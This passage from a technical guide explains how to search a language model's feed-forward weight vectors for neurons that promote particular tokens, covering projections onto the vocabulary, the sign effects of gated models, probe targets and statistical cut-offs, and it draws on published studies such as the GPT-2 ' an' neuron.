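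This measure requires finding each neuron's top 100 tokens, which takes about 59 billion dot products for the whole model instead of 458,752. It also works for down vectors. In a gated model, you would compute it twice, the second time with the sign of each vector reversed, because it ignores the bottom of the token list.

The search for "dog" produced a clear spike at neuron 1,442 in layer 26. That neuron's other top tokens included "puppy" and words for dog in other languages. The search for "California" found neuron 313 in layer 32, the last layer, and that neuron also had high scores for Sacramento and LA. Davies then clamped each neuron, fixing its output at values from −500 to 500, and recorded the model's next-word probabilities.

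With the prompt "My favourite animal is", strongly positive values of the neuron raised the probability of "dog" above 0.9, and strongly negative ones reduced it to zero. With the prompt "I live in", the probability of "California" rose to nearly 1 when the neuron's value was strongly negative. Davies calls this result curious and doesn't explain the sign, but he suggests that the curve was so steep because the neuron is in the final layer.

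The likely explanation is that Davies read one set of weights and the clamping tested another. The up vector helps determine when a neuron responds, but the neuron adds a separate set of weights, its down vector, to the stream. If the California neuron's down vector points away from the direction for "California", a positive activation lowers the word's logit and a negative one raises it. The dot product of the down vector with that token direction would show whether it does.

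Davies doesn't specify whether he fixed the value before or after multiplying by the gate, so another explanation is possible. If he fixed the up vector's dot product at −500 and the gate's Swish value on this prompt was −0.2, the activation would be +100. Then the −500 setting would promote "California" through a down vector with a positive score. Under either explanation, we can't tell from the up vector's score which sign promotes the word.

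The success with "dog" suggests that this neuron's up and down vectors point in similar directions. Davies also fixed the neuron at 145 in the Instruct version of the model, which Meta further trained as an assistant. When he asked for its favourite animal, the altered model's answers were always about dogs, while the unaltered model's answers also included elephants, cats and sloths. The search evidently found neurons with some connection to both words, but its results didn't indicate that the effect would be reversed for one of the words.

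Davies also found that the highest-scoring token of an up vector was the same in the original and Instruct models for 75.4% of neurons, so results from one version will often, but not always, carry over to the other. Davies's search for "Dumbledore" turned up a more general "wizard" neuron. With that neuron clamped, the model listed wizards as its favourite characters, but not Dumbledore. "Sherlock Holmes" did have its own dominant neuron.

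### When the input and output vectors agree

Gerstner and Schütze measured how often neurons write what they detect by computing the cosine similarity between the up and down vectors of every neuron in 12 gated models, including Llama 3.1 8B, two Gemma 2 models and two Qwen2.5 models. A high positive value means that the neuron tends to strengthen a direction already present in the residual stream, which they call enrichment. A strongly negative value means that it tends to weaken that direction, which they call depletion.

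In all 12 models, the median similarity was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons had an output vector whose cosine similarity with at least one of their input vectors was above 0.5 in absolute value. In layers 7 to 11, the share reached half. In more than 80% of these neurons, the up and down vectors were similar and the gate vector pointed in a different direction.

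In the early-middle layers, an up vector's top tokens are often a fair guide to what the neuron promotes. Near the end of the model, the sign is more likely to be reversed. The two neurons that Davies found fit this pattern loosely, since the one with the reversed effect was in the last layer and the other was six layers earlier. But a median is weak evidence about any single neuron. The pattern also makes up vectors less reliable for a search, because neurons that strongly promote or suppress a small set of tokens occur mostly in the final layers.

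Gerstner and Schütze counted these neurons in OLMo-7B. From about 352,000 neurons, they selected the 1,729 with extremely high vocabulary kurtosis, which means that a few extreme tokens dominate the output projection. The totals below combine categories from their results, again with a threshold of 0.5 for calling two vectors similar.

| Output vector compared with the input vectors | Neurons | Share |
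|---|---|---|
| Similar to neither | 1,029 | 60% |
| Aligned with the gate vector only, in either direction | 342 | 20% |
| Opposite to the up vector | 275 | 16% |
| Similar to the up vector | 83 | 5% |

Only about one in twenty of the neurons most worth finding has an up vector that clearly points the same way as its down vector. The threshold somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, since a cosine similarity of 0.4 is far above chance in 4,096 dimensions. One neuron in the "similar to neither" group promotes "there", while its input vectors respond to "here" and "therein". Reading its up vector would suggest the right topic but not the right word.

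In most neurons, the gate and up vectors are close to perpendicular. They can still relate to the same word, because two perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine similarity of 0.7 with a third. In what Gerstner and Schütze call double checking, the neuron gets a strong positive activation only if the input has a high dot product with both vectors, which makes its response more precise than a single vector would.

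These layer patterns may be specific to gated models. Gerstner and Schütze note that previous work on GPT-2, which has no gates, found that the neurons that weaken what they detect were mostly in earlier layers.

### What projecting the other weights can reveal

Input vectors are still worth reading to learn what a neuron responds to. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended vocabulary projection from the output vectors to all the main weight matrices of a transformer. Dar and colleagues regard the residual stream as a sum of vectors that each stand for some concept, so they treat an input vector as a concept detector. They find out what it detects by taking its dot product with every token's vector.

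In about 5% of GPT-2 Medium's neurons, the 100 highest-scoring tokens for the input vector include at least 15 of the 100 highest-scoring tokens for the output vector. These neurons often have a recognisable topic, such as media, months or organs of the body. Two random lists would share 0.2 tokens on average, so an overlap of 15 is far above chance. Most neurons have less overlap than that, however, so the input list is a poor substitute for the output list even in a model without a gate.

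Dar and colleagues multiplied pairs of attention matrices and projected both sides of the product onto the vocabulary, which gives a score for every pair of tokens. For the matrices that carry information between positions, a high score means attending to one token promotes the other. The highest-scoring pairs in some attention heads were related by gender, geography or spelling. A search of the feed-forward vectors can't find these effects, because attention writes to the residual stream through its own weights.

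Dar and colleagues also trained the top three layers of a small GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and projected the changes in the weights. Words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence" appeared in the changes to the feed-forward input vectors and to three of the four attention matrices. They didn't appear in the changes to the feed-forward output vectors or the attention output matrix, which Dar and colleagues found curious. This is possibly because the model was now classifying reviews instead of predicting the next word, so it didn't have to promote words of praise or blame. In this experiment, someone who read only the output vectors would have missed what the model had learned to detect.

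Projecting an input vector also requires choosing which token vectors to use. GPT-2 and Gemma 2 use the same matrix to look up the vectors for input tokens and to compute the output logits, but many models have two separate matrices. Gerstner and Schütze sometimes tried the input matrix for early neurons in OLMo-7B. With that matrix, "Philippines" and "Manila" appeared in the output projection of a layer 4 neuron that is active on "Philippines". The output matrix is the right one for a search aimed at the model's predictions, because the model uses it to compute the logits.

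Avrahamy and colleagues tested whether the vocabulary content of gate vectors matches what the neurons respond to. They used an optimisation method to split each gate vector into components dominated by a few tokens, and had a language model describe each component. They then checked whether texts matching the description activated the neuron more strongly than other texts. Across two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, between 46% and 71% of components passed, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. The descriptions drew on example texts as well as on the tokens, so this isn't a test of the weights alone. A simpler method, which repeatedly took the top tokens of the unsplit vector, did no better than chance in Gemma 2. Gate vectors do contain information about what activates a neuron, but the top tokens of the unsplit vector are an unreliable guide to it.

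### Checking that the right matrix is loaded

Checking the shapes catches a wrong axis but not a wrong matrix. A more reliable check is to run the model's own down-projection on a vector that is 1 for one neuron and 0 for all the others. The result is that neuron's output vector, which should equal the row or column that the search uses. If the layer has a bias, as GPT-2's does, subtracting the result for a vector of zeros removes it before the comparison. This check works whatever the matrix is called and however the library stores it.

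One can also run a short text through the model, record a layer's activations and output, and sum the output vectors, each weighted by its activation. The sum plus any bias should match the recorded output, apart from rounding. In TransformerLens, `hook_post` holds the activations, `hook_pre` holds the gate dot products, and `hook_pre_linear` holds the up dot products. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.gated_mlp module* page, these hooks are available for gated models only in compatibility mode with processed weights. The comparison must then use the processed matrices too.

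GPT-2 Large can be used to test the whole search because the top result is known. Ranking its output vectors by their dot product with " an" should put a neuron from layer 31 first. Layer numbers start from zero here and in GLUScope, but Davies starts from one, so his "dog" neuron in layer 26 is in the layer that the Transformers library labels 25.

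## Building the target and running the search

Searching a model for the vectors that promote a word takes one matrix multiplication per layer. Choosing a vector to represent the word or concept is harder, as is working out what the top-ranked neurons actually promote.

### The procedure

1. Fold the gain of the final normalisation into the unembedding matrix, and subtract the average token direction from every token direction.
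2. Build the target direction, a single vector of the same length as the residual stream. In the simplest case it is the direction of one token.
3. In each layer, take the dot product of the target with every output vector.
4. Pool the scores from all layers and sort them. In a gated model, sort by absolute value and keep the sign.
5. For each vector near the top, compute its scores for the whole vocabulary and read the highest 30 or so tokens. If the vector's score was negative, reverse its sign first.

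In pseudocode, with the matrices stored as in Llama:

```
U = unembedding * gain                     # one row per token
U = U - average row of U
t = U[" tea"]                              # the target direction

for each layer:
    scores[layer] = t @ down_proj[layer]   # one score per neuron

candidates = all neurons, sorted by |score|, largest first

for each of the first 50 candidates:
    v = sign(score) * the neuron's column of down_proj
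    print the 30 tokens with the highest U @ v
```

If the model uses LayerNorm, one should also subtract the mean of each row of `U` from that row's entries. This has the same effect on the scores as centring the output vectors.

Step 5 runs the search in reverse, from the vector back to the words, because a vector that ranks high for " tea" may promote " coffee" more. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 128,000 tokens, the search takes 458,752 dot products. Reading 50 candidates takes more, about 6.4 million, but that is still very little for a modern computer.

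Geva and colleagues searched only in the reverse direction when they wanted vectors that would make GPT-2's output less toxic. They listed the top 30 tokens of every output vector and looked for words such as "safe" and "peace". They picked ten vectors in under five minutes, including one that promotes "peaceful", "stable" and "calm". This works well for a loose theme like harmlessness, which has no obvious target token.

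### One token: the " an" neuron

A single token is the easiest target to interpret because the score concerns only one logit. The best-documented example is the neuron for " an" in GPT-2 Large, described in Miller and Neo's *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*.

They first needed a prompt that made " an" the most likely next token, which was surprisingly hard to find. They settled on "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", preceded by a similar sentence about a pear. The model gave " an" a probability of 64%. When they changed "apple" to "lemon", it predicted " a" instead.

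They then used activation patching. They ran the lemon prompt, substituted the apple prompt's activations one component at a time, and measured how much of the apple prompt's logit difference between " an" and " a" came back. Patching the whole feed-forward layer 31 recovered 49% of the difference. Patching only neuron 892 recovered 50%, so the layer's other 5,119 neurons together produced no net gain.

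Patching shows only that the neuron matters for this pair of prompts, so Miller and Neo ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text and grouped the positions by the neuron's activation. The higher the activation, the more often " an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. " an" was the top prediction only about 1,500 times in the sample, although the token occurred 12,000 times, so the results at the highest activations come from relatively few cases.

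The weights fit this behaviour. The neuron ranks first in the row for " an", and " an" is one of a few clear outliers in the neuron's column. The match is more convincing because Miller and Neo found the neuron through its effect on a prediction and looked at its output vector only afterwards, so they hadn't selected it for a high score.

This is still a single success, so it can't show how often the model relies on the top vector in a token's row. In the comments on the original post, the researchers explain that " an" was the first thing they looked at, during a 48-hour hackathon, and that they kept going because the result was exciting. Some other neurons also had fairly high scores for " an", and the model may use them in contexts where neuron 892 is inactive.

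### Neurons and tokens that match each other best

Miller and Neo next looked for similar neurons by searching across all tokens. For each token, they found the neuron with the highest score and measured its lead over the second-highest. They expected a neuron with a large lead to track its token closely, because the model would have no good substitute for that neuron.

This search led them to the " though" neuron, number 1,921 in layer 28. But its activation tracked predictions of " though" much less cleanly than the " an" neuron's tracked predictions of " an". The " though" neuron also promotes " however", and in their plot, every case where it was active but the model predicted " however" counts as a failure to predict " though".

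They therefore also required the token to be the neuron's own highest-scoring token. They ranked the pairs that met both conditions by multiplying the neuron's lead over other neurons by the token's lead over other tokens. The following invented scores show the difference.

| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| " an" | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| " though" | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| " however" | 0 | 4.5 | 2 |

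Under the first rule, " an" and " though" tie, because the best neuron for each scores 4 higher than the next-best neuron. But neuron 1 scores 5 higher for " an" than for its next token, while neuron 2 scores only 0.5 higher for " though" than for " however". Multiplying the two gaps gives 20 for " an" and 2 for " though". The token " however" isn't paired with a neuron, because its best neuron scores higher for " though".

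In GPT-2 Large, the highest-ranked pair was the token "i" and neuron 4,142 in layer 33. For each of the top five pairs, the neuron's activation correlated strongly with predictions of the paired token.

The rule is designed to find clean pairs wherever they exist, and it is often too strict for someone who starts with a particular word. The word may have no partner, like " however" in the table. The rule would also rank a neuron low if it promotes " though", " tho" and " however" about equally, but that neuron is a good result if the aim is to find a concept.

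### Spellings and languages

Most common words have several tokens, which differ in capitalization and in whether they start with a space. Choosing the wrong one can lead to a different neuron. For example, one of Miller and Neo's top five token-neuron pairs involves "an" without the space, which GPT-2 rarely uses as a word on its own. The neuron in that pair is neuron 4,549 in layer 34, not the " an" neuron.

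More often, a single vector promotes several spellings. The " an" neuron also has high scores for "An" and " An". The same pattern appears in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small gated model that Meta released in 2024. Among the first 20 neurons in layer 13, one has "coming" and "Coming" as its top tokens, with raw scores of up to 0.31. Another has five variants of "det", and a third has five variants of "for".

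These vectors are a minority. For 15 of the 20 neurons, no token has a score above 0.11 in absolute value, and most of their top tokens look unrelated. Across the model, the neurons that match some token strongly are mostly in the later layers. Even with low scores, one of the 15 has related words among its top five tokens, including "disconnected", "connection" and "connect". The ranking ignores signs, so this neuron might promote some of these words and suppress others. Step 5 therefore sorts the scores with their signs.

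A word's translations can matter as much as its spellings. In Qwen2.5-3B, a vector in layer 26 promotes Chinese expressions for "failed" and "not enough" along with the German "nicht". Someone who searched only for " failed" might find this vector far down the ranking, or not at all.

The simplest way to handle a token's variants is to search for each one separately and compare the rankings. To get a single ranking, a researcher can rank the vectors by their highest score across the variants, which keeps vectors that promote only one of them. Averaging the scores instead favours vectors that promote them all.

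### Several words at once

The same choice arises when several different words stand for a concept, such as " tea", " coffee" and " juice" for drinks. A common approach is to average their token directions and use the result as the target. Because the dot product is linear, a vector's score against the average direction is the average of its scores for the individual words. Averaging therefore adds no information to the separate scores, but it produces a single list in which vectors that promote most of the words tend to rank higher.

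The drawback is that token directions differ in length, and a long one can dominate the average. For example, without centring, if " tea" has the direction (1, 0) and " chai" has the direction (0, 5), their average is (0.5, 2.5). This has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with " chai" but only 0.20 with " tea".

| | Vector A: (1, 0.1) | Vector B: (0, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Score for " tea" | 1 | 0 |
| Score for " chai" | 0.5 | 2 |
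| Average score | 0.75 | 1 |
| Average after scaling both directions to length 1 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

Vector B scores higher on the plain average even though it has no effect on the logit for " tea". If both token directions are first scaled to length 1, vector A scores higher. The plain average correctly reflects that B raises the two logits by more in total, but someone looking for a concept usually wants every word to count equally. In that case, the directions should be scaled before averaging.

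Avrahamy and colleagues found that their method repeatedly converged on glitch tokens, which rarely appeared in training, because the vectors of these tokens had extreme lengths. They fixed this by excluding the tokens. Miller and Neo also found a group of odd tokens that scored very high and appeared near the top of many neurons' lists. They suspected hubness, the tendency of a few points in a high-dimensional space to be close neighbours of very many others. Such tokens don't belong in a target, and their presence in a candidate's list gives little information about the candidate.

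Keyword search with the *LM-Debugger* tool avoids averaging. Geva and colleagues entered "terrible, mediocre, boring" to find vectors for negative reviews and "spacious, superb, delicious" to find vectors for positive ones. They had grouped all the model's output vectors into clusters by cosine similarity. They picked one good vector for each sentiment and added others from its cluster, for a total of five or six per sentiment. A search can also be extended without clusters, by using a good vector it found as the target for the next search.

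### The difference between two tokens

For a contrast such as " an" versus " a", the natural target is one token direction minus the other, which cancels whatever the two share. The patching experiment measured this difference, but Miller and Neo ranked the neurons by their scores for " an" alone. They note that the neuron could have had the same effect on the difference by suppressing " a". They would have missed such a neuron with their ranking, but could have found it by ranking on the difference.

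The difference between the two scores doesn't show whether a vector promotes " an" or suppresses " a". A vector that scores 3 for " an" and 0 for " a" gets the same result as one that scores 0 and −3, so it helps to record both scores for each candidate. Subtraction also works for groups of words. Subtracting the average direction of some negative adjectives from that of some positive ones gives a target for sentiment and largely removes what adjectives have in common.

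### Concepts that span several tokens

Many names and technical terms have no token of their own. Benz and colleagues asked GPT-2 XL to complete "Elon Musk was born in" and applied the logit lens at each layer. The first sign of South Africa appeared in layer 39, where the token "Cape", probably the start of "Cape Town", ranked eighth. Three layers later, "South" ranked first.

At that position, the model predicts only the next token, so a vector that helps it answer "South Africa" has to promote " South". The token " Africa" becomes relevant one position later, when the model may use different neurons. Averaging the two directions therefore mixes two separate steps of the prediction. Searching for " South" alone makes more sense, but it will also return vectors for compass points and for South Korea. Step 5 can help separate them, because a vector for South Africa is more likely to also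 promote related names. One can also search for those names directly if they are single tokens.

Adding a distinctive word fragment to the target may also help. One of the ten vectors that Geva and colleagues picked by hand promotes both "transparency" and "parency", and another promotes "reconc", the beginning of "reconcile", along with "respectful" and "peacefully". A short fragment such as "re" begins too many unrelated words to be useful. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that their method's success might depend on how a model splits text into tokens.

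### A probe as the target

When no words capture a concept well, researchers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to distinguish two kinds of text from the model's internal states. The probe's weights form a vector with as many dimensions as the stream, so it can replace the token direction in the search. A high score means that an output vector pushes the stream towards one of the probe's two classes. Only step 5 shows which words that vector promotes. Researchers have used this approach to find vectors that promote toxic language.

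In *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a probe as the search target for true-or-false logic puzzles in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained the probe on the final hidden state to predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False", and it was right 94% to 98% of the time. They then ranked all output vectors by cosine similarity with the probe, kept the top 0.1% and projected the most similar ones onto the vocabulary. Most of the vectors they kept were in the later layers. In Mistral-7B, a vector in layer 19 promotes "true", "truth" and "correct", and one in layer 26 promotes "verification" and "verify". Both ranked near the top for two different sets of puzzles, which suggests the result doesn't depend much on the training examples.

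Other vectors on their lists have less to do with truth. In Llama-2-7B, one promotes "Tr", "tr", "tram" and "trim", and another promotes "tub", "tap" and "tile". This is probably because the probe learned to predict the model's choice between two tokens from the last layer, so its direction is likely close to the direction for "True" minus the direction for "False". Vectors that favour words beginning with the same letters also score well against it. Searching with the plain token difference might have found many of the same vectors without training a probe, and would have been a useful comparison.

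Xie and colleagues also observed that the top vectors consistently lean towards "True". But the probe points towards "True", so the ranking selects for this, and vectors that promote "False" would be at the bottom. They also used singular value decomposition to combine the top 100 vectors into one main direction, which leaned towards words such as "false" and "not" in most cases. They took this as a sign that the model's predictions need calibration. However, the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, and reversing it would bring the lowest-ranked words to the top.

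Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoid some of these problems in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to combine a few given numbers into an equation that equals a target number. After each attempt, the model writes either "(this works)" or "(not" followed by the target number. They trained probes on the model's state just before the opening bracket to tell correct attempts from incorrect ones. The next token is a bracket in both cases, so the probes can't succeed by predicting the next token.

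They trained a separate probe for each layer, and accuracy was usually above 90% after the first few layers. From each layer, they selected the 50 output vectors most similar to the probe's "correct" direction and the 50 most similar to its "incorrect" direction. Most of the interpretable vectors were in the second half of the model. One in layer 29 promotes "yes" and "exactly". Several associated with incorrect attempts promote mainly Chinese expressions, such as those for "lack" and "impossible", so an English word list would have been a poor way to find them.

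Lee and colleagues also read the vectors with their signs reversed, because neurons in a gated model can have negative activations. A layer 30 vector that promotes "correctly" and "accurately" promotes "wrong", "incorrect" and "invalid" when reversed. A layer 27 vector for "inefficient" and "disadvantage" becomes one for "successfully". The reversal doesn't always give a clear opposite. For example, another layer 27 vector promotes "impossible" and "neither", but its reverse promotes "might" and "maybe".

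## Choosing a cut-off: how many vectors to keep

A search of Llama 3.1 8B ranks 458,752 neurons, and the ranking doesn't show where the relevant ones end. In 2022, Geva and colleagues set no general threshold on the dot product. They sampled ten vectors at random from each layer to look for concepts, and picked ten by hand to reduce toxicity. They did use a threshold to find unusually extreme updates, ±10 for GPT-2 and ±5 for the Wikipedia model, but they applied it to effective scores, which include the activation. Researchers have since chosen cut-offs for the dot product alone in several ways.

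### A fixed number or a fixed score

The simplest rule keeps a fixed number of vectors. Neo and colleagues kept 40 neurons in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large, a total of 200 out of the model's 184,320. They chose these layers because the highest-scoring neuron for most tokens was late in the model. In smaller models they used the last three or four layers and kept the top 20. Lee and colleagues also kept a fixed number, 50 vectors per layer. Xie and colleagues' rule differs only in that they kept the top 0.1%, so the number grows with the size of the model.

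Keeping a fixed number of vectors makes the reading manageable, but you get the same number whether the model has hundreds that promote the token or none. Even if all the scores in Llama 3.1 8B were random draws from a normal distribution, the top 50 would look like outliers, at least about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, and a reader would probably find a theme in some of their token lists.

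Neo and colleagues compared their selected neurons with 20 random neurons from each of the same layers. They used GPT-4 to explain which attention heads activate a neuron and in what contexts, and its explanations worked less well for the random neurons than for the selected ones. This suggests that the selected neurons differ from a typical neuron in their layer, but it doesn't show whether keeping 40 was better than keeping 10 or 400.

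The alternative is to keep every vector that scores above a fixed threshold, such as 0.2. This works only if a score of 0.2 means the same thing for every word and every model. A score is proportional to the length of the token direction, and *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that tokens with a low probability of being generated tend to have longer directions. If the direction for " chai" is twice as long as the one for " tea", a vector needs only half the alignment to pass the threshold for " chai".

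Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, but the values likely to arise by chance do depend on the number of dimensions. For two random directions in *d* dimensions, it has a standard deviation of about 1/√*d*, which is 0.036 in GPT-2 small and 0.016 in Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-2 small, a cosine similarity of 0.1 is 2.8 standard deviations above zero, and about 100 of the 36,864 neurons would reach it by chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, it is 6.4 standard deviations above zero, and almost no neurons would reach it by chance.

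### Standard deviations and the chance level

One option is to keep the vectors whose scores are more than, say, four standard deviations above the mean of the target token's row. This cut-off scales with the scores, so the length of the token direction, which multiplies the whole row, doesn't affect which vectors are kept.

This rule also makes it easy to calculate how many vectors would pass by chance. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 0.135% of the 458,752 vectors, or 619, would score more than three standard deviations above the mean. The last column of the table counts vectors at both ends of the distribution, because in a gated model a strongly negative score matters as much as a positive one.

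| Cut-off | GPT-2 small, 36,864 neurons | Llama 3.1 8B, 458,752 neurons | Llama 3.1 8B, both signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 50 | 619 | 1,239 |
| 4 standard deviations | 1.2 | 15 | 29 |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A cut-off of three standard deviations lets through hundreds of meaningless vectors here, though it would be strict in many experiments. The number of chance results also grows in proportion to the number of searches, so searching for ten words produces ten times as many as searching for one. A search over all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary involves 59 billion scores, of which about 17,000 would exceed five standard deviations by chance.

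### Why real scores have heavier tails

Real scores include more extreme values than a normal distribution does, partly because training aligns some neurons with particular tokens. These are the neurons the search is meant to find.

Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, found a similar unevenness in how much neurons matter for rare words. In the last layer of Pythia models, they fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured how much the model's prediction error on rare words changed. A group of 1.7% of the neurons had an exceptionally large influence. About 11% more followed a power law, in which influence declines steadily with rank, and the remaining 87% had very little influence. Early in training the neurons were much more alike. The measured influence depends on activations as well as static scores. But a neuron in the last layer can affect the prediction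 only through the final normalisation and the logits, so very uneven influence makes very uneven scores likely.

Output vectors also differ in length, which produces heavy tails even if every vector points in a random direction. Suppose the scores of 90% of the vectors in Llama 3.1 8B have a standard deviation of 1, and the other 10% of vectors are three times as long, so their scores have a standard deviation of 3. The standard deviation of the whole row is then 1.34. About 1,700 vectors score more than four of these standard deviations above the mean, compared with 15 under a normal distribution, and about 580 score more than five above it, compared with 0.1. Practically all of them are long vectors. A score five standard deviations above the mean is therefore weak evidence until length has been ruled out as the explanation.

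### Comparing with random vectors and random words

A simulation estimates how many vectors would pass the cut-off by chance better than the normal distribution does. It replaces each output vector with a random vector of the same length, repeats the search, and counts how many pass. In the example with long and short vectors, the random search would also return about 1,700 above four standard deviations, so chance could explain the real search's result. If the real search returns 40 vectors and the random one averages 2, chance could explain about 5% of the selection.

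To test how annotators read the lists, Geva and colleagues drew ten random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones. Annotators then looked for concepts among the top 30 tokens of each. In GPT-2, they assigned 37% of the real vectors' top tokens to a concept, and 16% of the random vectors'. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. People evidently often find patterns in meaningless lists. The gap was proportionally wider for concepts based on meaning, which covered 24.9% of the real vectors' tokens in GPT-2 and 4% of the random ones'.

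Trained vectors can easily outscore random directions because they have a lot in common that random ones lack. If most vectors in a layer point slightly towards common words, they will all outscore random vectors on " the". *Reader--Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) therefore uses other neurons from the same model, with output vectors of the same length, as some of its controls. Gurnee and colleagues used another strict comparison when they looked for matching neurons in different models, replacing a layer's neurons with random mixtures of them. Doing the same with output vectors would test whether single neurons match a word better than arbitrary combinations of the same weights do.

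One can also keep the real vectors and change the target token. For " tea", this means repeating the search for perhaps 1,000 other tokens that are about as common, and counting how many vectors pass for each. The frequencies should match because rare tokens tend to have longer directions and some neurons promote or suppress tokens according to how common they are. Token counts from a sample of text are enough to match them. For models whose final normalisation has a bias, *Measuring Affinity* instead uses the dot product of the token direction with that bias, which requires no text. This dot product is the part of the token's logit that stays the same on every input, and it is related to the token's overall probability.

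Whether a result looks unusual can depend on whether it is compared with random words or random vectors. Suppose " tea" has two dedicated neurons, and so do most common nouns. Both neurons stand out against random vectors, but having two is ordinary for a common noun. Random vectors are therefore the right comparison for deciding whether a match is more than noise, and random words are the right one for deciding whether the model devotes unusually many vectors to the target.

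### One ranking for the model or one per layer

Scores can vary much more in some layers than in others, so ranking neurons across the whole model may produce a different list from ranking them within each layer. Here are four invented neurons from two layers whose average score is zero.

| Neuron | Layer | Score | Standard deviation in the layer | Score in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
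| A | 10 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 6 |
| B | 10 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| C | 30 | 1.40 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| D | 30 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

Keeping the two highest scores gives C and D. Ranking by standard deviations within the layer gives A and B, and keeping the best neuron of each layer gives A and C.

The raw score is the right one for finding the neurons with the largest direct effect at a given activation. C raises the word's logit more than twice as much as A does. But A stands out from its layer far more than C, so it is the better candidate for a neuron that training has specialised for the word. Standardising within layers also removes the part of the heavy tail that comes from differences between layers, though not the part that comes from differences in vector length within a layer. Gurnee and colleagues similarly reported each neuron's properties as a percentile within its layer so that they could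 compare layers and models.

A fixed quota per layer is the most lenient option. In Llama 3.1 8B, keeping 50 vectors from each of the 32 layers returns 1,600, and if scores were normally distributed, the weakest in each layer would be only 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. The quota also returns vectors from layers unrelated to the word. It makes sense for comparing layers, but since every layer returns the same number of vectors, that number doesn't show where the word's neurons are.

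### The word's rank in the neuron's own list

The rules so far sort the target's row. A researcher can also use each vector's column, keeping the vector only if the target is among its top 30 tokens. The rule that pairs each token with its best neuron and each neuron with its best token is a stricter version of this, and Davies's normalised probability serves a similar purpose. All of these exclude vectors that raise the target only as a side effect of raising many other words. The length of the output vector doesn't matter, since it doesn't change the order within a column.

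Even a random vector has a top 30 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 vectors, so their top-30 lists have about 13.8 million places for 128,256 different tokens. The average token therefore appears in 107 lists and comes first in 3.6 of them, whatever the weights are. Finding 100 vectors with " tea" in their top 30 is no evidence that the model has many vectors for tea.

The rule can also exclude good vectors. GPT-2 small has 36,864 output vectors and 50,257 tokens, so at least 13,393 tokens are not the top token of any vector. A vector that promotes 50 drinks about equally may well rank " tea" 35th. The relevant test for that vector is whether " tea" scores clearly above most of the vocabulary.

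Standard deviations can also set the cut-off within a column. Avrahamy and colleagues used them to pick out the tokens that dominate a projection, as a step in splitting neurons into parts. They counted a token if its score was more than *k* standard deviations from the projection's mean, so the number of tokens could vary. They tried 4, 6 and 8 for *k*, and the best combination of settings used 4. With Llama's vocabulary, about eight tokens would pass that threshold by chance, counting both high and low scores, so a vector with only a few such tokens may have no real theme.

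### Filtering by the shape of the projection

A vector that strongly promotes a handful of tokens and leaves the rest alone has a differently shaped projection from one that nudges every token a little. Two statistics describe the difference. Let *s* stand for the vector's score for a token, and let *μ* and *σ* be the mean and standard deviation of its scores across the whole vocabulary:

skew = average of ((*s* − *μ*) / *σ*)³

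kurtosis = average of ((*s* − *μ*) / *σ*)⁴ − 3

Raising the distances to the fourth power makes extreme scores count far more than moderate ones, so kurtosis is high when a few tokens have extreme scores. Subtracting 3 gives a normal distribution a kurtosis of zero. The third power keeps the sign, so skew is positive when the extreme tokens have high scores and negative when they have low ones. The table gives both values for some simple projections onto a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens.

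| Scores | Kurtosis | Skew |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for ten tokens, 0 for the others | 995 | 31.6 |
| −1 for ten tokens, 0 for the others | 995 | −31.6 |
| 1 for half the tokens, −1 for the other half | −2 | 0 |
| Normally distributed | 0 | 0 |

Real projections are never this clean, so their kurtosis values are much less extreme. Some publications also don't subtract 3. Gurnee and colleagues describe a normal distribution as having a kurtosis of about 3, so their threshold of 10 in one analysis probably corresponds to 7 in the formula above.

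#### Neurons that promote, suppress or divide

Gurnee and colleagues used these statistics to sort the neurons of GPT-2 Medium. A prediction neuron has high kurtosis and positive skew, and it raises a coherent set of tokens, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron also has high kurtosis but negative skew. One of these lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. They identified partition neurons, which shift most of the vocabulary, by the high variance of their scores. Their example raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

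A kurtosis filter is especially useful for excluding partition neurons. A neuron that promotes tokens with a leading space may score high for " tea", but it also scores high for tens of thousands of other tokens.

In GPT-2 Medium, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the model onwards, with a sudden shift towards suppression neurons at the very end. The pattern was nearly the same in five copies of the model trained from different random starting points, and largely the same in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The suppression neurons for a set of tokens were active far more often when the next token belonged to that set. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that these neurons respond when such a token is plausible but uncertain, and so keep the model from being overconfident. A search that keeps only positive scores would miss them, although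 they are closely tied to the tokens they suppress.

The comparison across copies also supports using shape as a filter. In one copy, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons had close counterparts in the others, meaning neurons active on the same text. In the later layers, almost all of these neurons belonged to one of the three types. The researchers also had to choose a cut-off here, and they acknowledge that no principled threshold separates neurons with a counterpart from those without.

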